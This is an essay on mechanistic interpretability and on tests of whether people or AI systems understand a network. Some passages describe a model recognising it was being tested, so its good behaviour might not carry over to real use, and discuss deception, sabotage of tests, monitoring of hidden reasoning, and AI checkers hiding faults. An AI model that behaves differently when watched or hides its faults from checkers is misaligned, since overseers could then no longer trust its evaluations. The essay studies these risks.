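Having several explanations isn't always a problem. The fire alarm's computational and algorithmic descriptions are both true, and an engineer may need either. Two incompatible accounts of the same steps can't both be true, but they may give the same answers to every question a particular user has. Where they differ, researchers can look for an intervention for which they predict different results, and test it. This requires a second explanation, and nobody may have thought of one for most of the mechanisms Anthropic found.

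### Concepts that people may not have

All this research assumes that people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption *explanatory optimism* and offer it as a conjecture. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Networks may instead rely on *alien concepts*, which matter to their calculations but can't be made understandable to people by any explanation.

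A chess program may use concepts that no player has a word for but that a good player could learn. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for concepts missing from human games and picked positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in others and then tried new ones. All four did better afterwards. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players may also have learned to find good moves without being able to say what the concept was.

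In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words. They taught a language model a new word for a property of its answers, such as length, by adjusting only the numbers that represent that word. Putting the word in a prompt then controlled the property. This shows that people and models can share a new word, but people already understood what length is. If the word referred to something people had never noticed, they could use it to control the model without knowing what it meant.

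Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanatory optimism to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. They suggest that some minds may likewise be able to understand any other mind of a similar class. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person with enough paper can carry out any network's calculation, but that only produces a trace of its steps. To understand the network, they would also need a concise explanation. The conjecture is that one always exists, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for this and leave it to future work.

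The weak form also leaves open how to measure "most". Suppose researchers understand 95% of the features in a model, but the remaining 5% determine whether it deceives its users. They would understand most of the network but not the part they most need to know about. On the other hand, a network may be impossible for one person to understand even if it contains no alien concepts, because it has learned millions of ordinary facts such as the capital of Texas.

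### Is full reverse engineering the right aim?

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the aim of interpretability research to building a highly accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up this aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, reports that the team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for AI safety, and now chooses tasks on which it can measure whether a method helps.

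In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes what influenced the pivot, starting with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns associated with this recognition, suppressed them and checked whether the model behaved worse. They could do this with a usable feature, without knowing which circuits produced it.

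*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original aim, arguing that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is actually going on, and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits. It cites work on circuit sparsity, in which OpenAI researchers have trained networks with nearly all their weights set to zero. One such network learned to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit detects whether there is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, then uses attention to copy the type to the end. The researchers could follow the whole mechanism, but such networks are expensive to train and far less capable than the largest models.

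Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) reject the project more fundamentally in *Reify This*. They think interpretability researchers treat abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were concrete things inside the machine. The random network that Sutter and colleagues matched to an algorithm shows how this can happen. But the objection is less convincing against the clock network or the swap from Texas to California, where researchers used simple features to correctly predict what an intervention would do. After the swap, the model answered "Sacramento", which an artefact of the analysis would be unlikely to cause.

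Much of the disagreement between the DeepMind team and the defenders of the original aim depends on which question one wants to answer. A partial account may be enough to learn whether a model recognised a particular test. But to establish that a model will *never* sabotage a test, researchers would need to know about mechanisms that have not yet come into play, and a method that succeeds on a quarter of prompts can't provide that knowledge. A pragmatist can fairly reply that no method can yet provide it for a large model, and that safety problems already need attention.

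Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey said on December 3, 2026 that this was partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect activations directly, and to study models at other levels of abstraction. An activation monitor could catch a known kind of deception even if nobody can explain the circuit behind it. It is less likely to catch a kind that nobody has thought to look for, so some researchers still have good reason to pursue the older aim.

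## How can one test whether someone understands a system?

Asking people whether they understand a system is the easiest test, but an unreliable one. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to rate understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the mechanisms of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding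 again.

Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain the items than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta, so the drop can't be explained only by tests making people more modest. Later researchers found the illusion in novices, experts and children. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, and Ylikoski both note that scientists may share it.

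*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may overestimate their understanding of a device partly because they confuse knowing how to operate it with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who can pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may feel that they understand how the speaker works while knowing nothing about short-range radio.

These results support Trout's distrust of the feeling of understanding. But if understanding is an ability, we can test it by giving people tasks instead of relying on that feeling.

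### Five tasks and how to pass them without understanding

An obvious test is to ask the person to predict the system's output for a new input. In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from its input and parameters to its output in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. Páez quotes Lipton's remark that long rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than "comparatively compact neural networks".

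The fire-alarm network is simulatable by this definition, because anyone who can add and subtract can use its four formulas to work out its output for readings of 8 and 7. But they would only be following the steps by hand, and might never notice that the network returns the higher reading. Researchers now often use "simulatability" more loosely, to mean how well someone can predict a model's output by any method. A short time limit makes such a test harder to pass by calculating.

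People can also predict a system's outputs because they know its subject. The mammogram network agreed with expert radiologists on 90% of images, so a radiologist who had never heard of the network could predict its output 90% of the time by looking at the scans. A fair test therefore has to measure how much better people predict outputs with an explanation than without one.

What-if questions are more demanding, but the tester has to choose them well. Jonas and Kording, for example, had 10,530 correct answers to such questions about a chip but did not learn from them what its parts were for.

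Another task is to find a planted fault. Suppose a tester changes one weight in the fire alarm so that h₁ ignores the second reading. For readings of 3 and 7, the alarm now returns 10. Someone who knows that it should return the higher reading can see this is wrong. Someone who also knows what the neurons do can trace the fault to h₁, because the output is too high by 3, the first reading, and only h₁ receives that reading. But a technician with a backup of the original file could find the changed weight by comparing the two files, without knowing what any of the numbers do.

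We could also ask someone to change the system, for example to return the *lower* reading so that it can warn of frost. One solution is to reverse the signs of both weights into h₁ and subtract h₁ instead of adding it. For 3 and 7, h₁ is then 4, and the output is 7 − 4 = 3. A person who can only follow the trace would have to find this by trial and error. But an engineer could also collect examples of the right answers and retrain the network, which requires no knowledge of its neurons. Páez counts being able to fix, improve, profit from or game a system as signs of understanding, but these are good signs only if we know how the person did it.

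The remaining task is to explain the system so that somebody else can do all these things. It is hard to pass this test by luck, but the result depends on the student as well as the teacher. The novice who memorised the explanation of the rainbow could recite it to a gifted student, who might then understand rainbows better than the novice does. An expert might fail because the student is slow, or because the expert can't put their skill into words.

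### Easier to predict, harder to correct

People who do well on one of these tests can do badly on another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York. Most had help from a model that adds up an amount for each feature of a flat. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some people could see the amounts, while others saw only the model's predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the flats in the test, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

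People who could see the amounts in the two-feature version were much better at guessing what the model would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations as calculated from the published statistics. But they followed the model's predictions for ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would probably have helped them, because the model was more accurate on average than they were.

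The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so its prediction for an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who saw a black box, by about 0.2 standard deviations, even though the figure could have shown them the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

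The likely reason is that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who could see the amounts corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, the difference between the groups almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the unusual flats.

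People can predict a model's output if they know only about the model, but to catch its mistakes they must also know something about flats and think to check the model against that knowledge. A bank or hospital that wants its staff to catch mistakes should therefore test whether they can, rather than assume that a readable model is enough. However, the participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms at once.

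### Do a language model's explanations help people predict it?

A language model can explain its own answers in words, which gives researchers an easy way to test explanations. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, because "all aquatic animals swim". From this explanation, we would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, its explanation has misled us about the model, whether or not starfish swim.

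*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's answers to changed versions of a question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual two-stage test. A predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the explanation, and any improvement is due to the explanation.

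Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave this test to 28 volunteers, using yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be due to chance.

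Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the volunteers could apply to the new question. But they also contained persuasive details irrelevant to that question. One volunteer guessed correctly at first but changed the answer after reading a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs. Reading an explanation made the volunteers more confident but only a little more accurate, whereas writing one made people less confident in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments.

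Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and the explanations helped them far more than they helped people, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Testing an explanation on a model is therefore weak evidence of how it affects people's predictions.

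### Tests in which models are the judges

Models are cheap to test, however, so the largest studies use only them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had a panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, predict the answers for similar cases. They tested 7,000 pairs of cases and measured how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

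gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped.

Depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of explanations also left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

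Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gains, which were just over 30% in most cases, fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it doesn't depend on access to the model's own workings.

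*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to such tests because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues measured how much this matters for two of their models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of about 78%, compared with 36% for the real explanations. Random variation in the model's answers therefore accounts for some of the explanations' shortfall from 100%, but less than half.

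Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools that read a model's activations, using odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when a function's two parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The predictor had to judge whether such a change would make a large difference.

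The table shows how well three predictors did on 1,294 of these claims. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Also a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
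| Also descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Also features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined. In one case, Gemma had to choose a streaming channel and copied "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, from another tool's default settings. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that fame explained the choice.

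In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools did help find quirks that researchers had trained into a model. A planted quirk is often easy to spot because it shows up in the activations as a concept with no source in the prompt. Natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, so a tool that does well at finding planted quirks may be of little use for finding natural ones.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictors only to read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't count against methods that intervene, such as the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also found no sign of special self-knowledge, since a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same data. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage, but on a different task, so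 the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### One benchmark for people and machines

All these experiments test whether someone can predict a model. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose a broader test that would apply to any scientific phenomenon and any test-taker. De Regt is one of the authors, and the proposal turns his account of understanding into three kinds of questions:

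- *What-questions* test whether someone has the relevant information, such as the charge of an electron.
- *Why-questions* test whether they can build an explanation, for example of why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate.
- *What-if questions* test whether they can use an explanation. If we hang the same weight from a spring four times as stiff, how long will each bounce take? (Half as long.) And what if the spring breaks?

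The question about the broken spring is useful because someone who has only memorised the formula may not notice that it no longer applies. Barman and colleagues keep the easier questions because a person who can't yet answer what-if questions may still understand something. The test gives a score rather than a pass or fail, and they admit that it would be hard to agree on how high a score is enough. They want experts in each field to write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. In November 2025, notes for de Regt's interview on the podcast Brain Inspired still described the project as work on whether such a benchmark is possible.

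Barman and colleagues also revise a test by Krenn and colleagues, who suggested that a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their test, a teacher, which may be a machine, explains a theory to a student. A referee then questions both, and the teacher passes if the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher could fail because of a bad student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions each time, and test the teacher separately.

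A common objection is that machines can pass tests for the wrong reasons. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on accidental patterns in the data, such as which answers contained the word "not". When researchers removed these patterns, BERT did no better than guessing.

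This is a strong objection to that test, but it doesn't show that understanding is more than an ability, because a better test of the same ability exposed the problem. Barman and colleagues add that we rarely inspect the mechanisms inside a student's head either, and rely on exams instead. Still, critics may suspect that no test will satisfy everyone. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) notes that chess served as a test of machine understanding for nearly 50 years, until machines mastered it and researchers moved on to something harder.

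### Could an AI be the receiver?

De Regt's epistemic account does not require the receiver of an explanation to be human, because it relies on skills and not on the feeling of understanding. If an AI could answer new what-if questions about a network, find the network's faults and say how to change it, a supporter of this account would have little reason to deny that the AI understood the network. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could still deny it, but would need a different account.

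Executing the trace is a laborious way for a person to cheat, but an AI with access to a computer can run even a large language model in a moment. The tester would have to either prevent this or count operations, as Gross and colleagues did for proofs, and ask the AI to predict the network's behavior on a whole class of inputs using far less computation than running it on each one.

Suppose an AI reads all forty thousand pages about the rejected loan and then passes such a test on the bank's network. On an epistemic account, the pages are an explanation for the AI, but not for the applicant or for the employee who has to decide whether to overturn the rejection. The AI may be able to give them a shorter version, and giving them the before-and-after test could show whether that version lets them understand. Hong and Roth's results suggest that asking them how confident they feel would be an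 unreliable way to find out.

Keil argues that science succeeds partly because scientists learn to use what other people understand. Similarly, a patient can benefit from a scan without studying radiology, but other radiologists can test the radiologist who reads it. If only AI systems understand the bank's network, other AI systems may have to test them, and those systems could share the same faults or have reasons to hide them.

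*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that confirming whether AI is reliable requires a check that doesn't rest wholly on the systems being checked, and that for now this check needs people who understand. This is true of only some questions. The bank's staff can check many of the AI's predictions by running the network themselves, which takes no understanding. But they can't test how the network will treat applicants in conditions they can't reproduce, such as a kind of recession that has never happened. In those cases they need to judge the AI's reasons, which requires someone who knows enough to reject them.

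The people who rely on the AI may also not notice what they lack. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people can believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. An employee who can ask the AI about any rejected loan may believe they understand the network until they have to explain a rejection without the AI.
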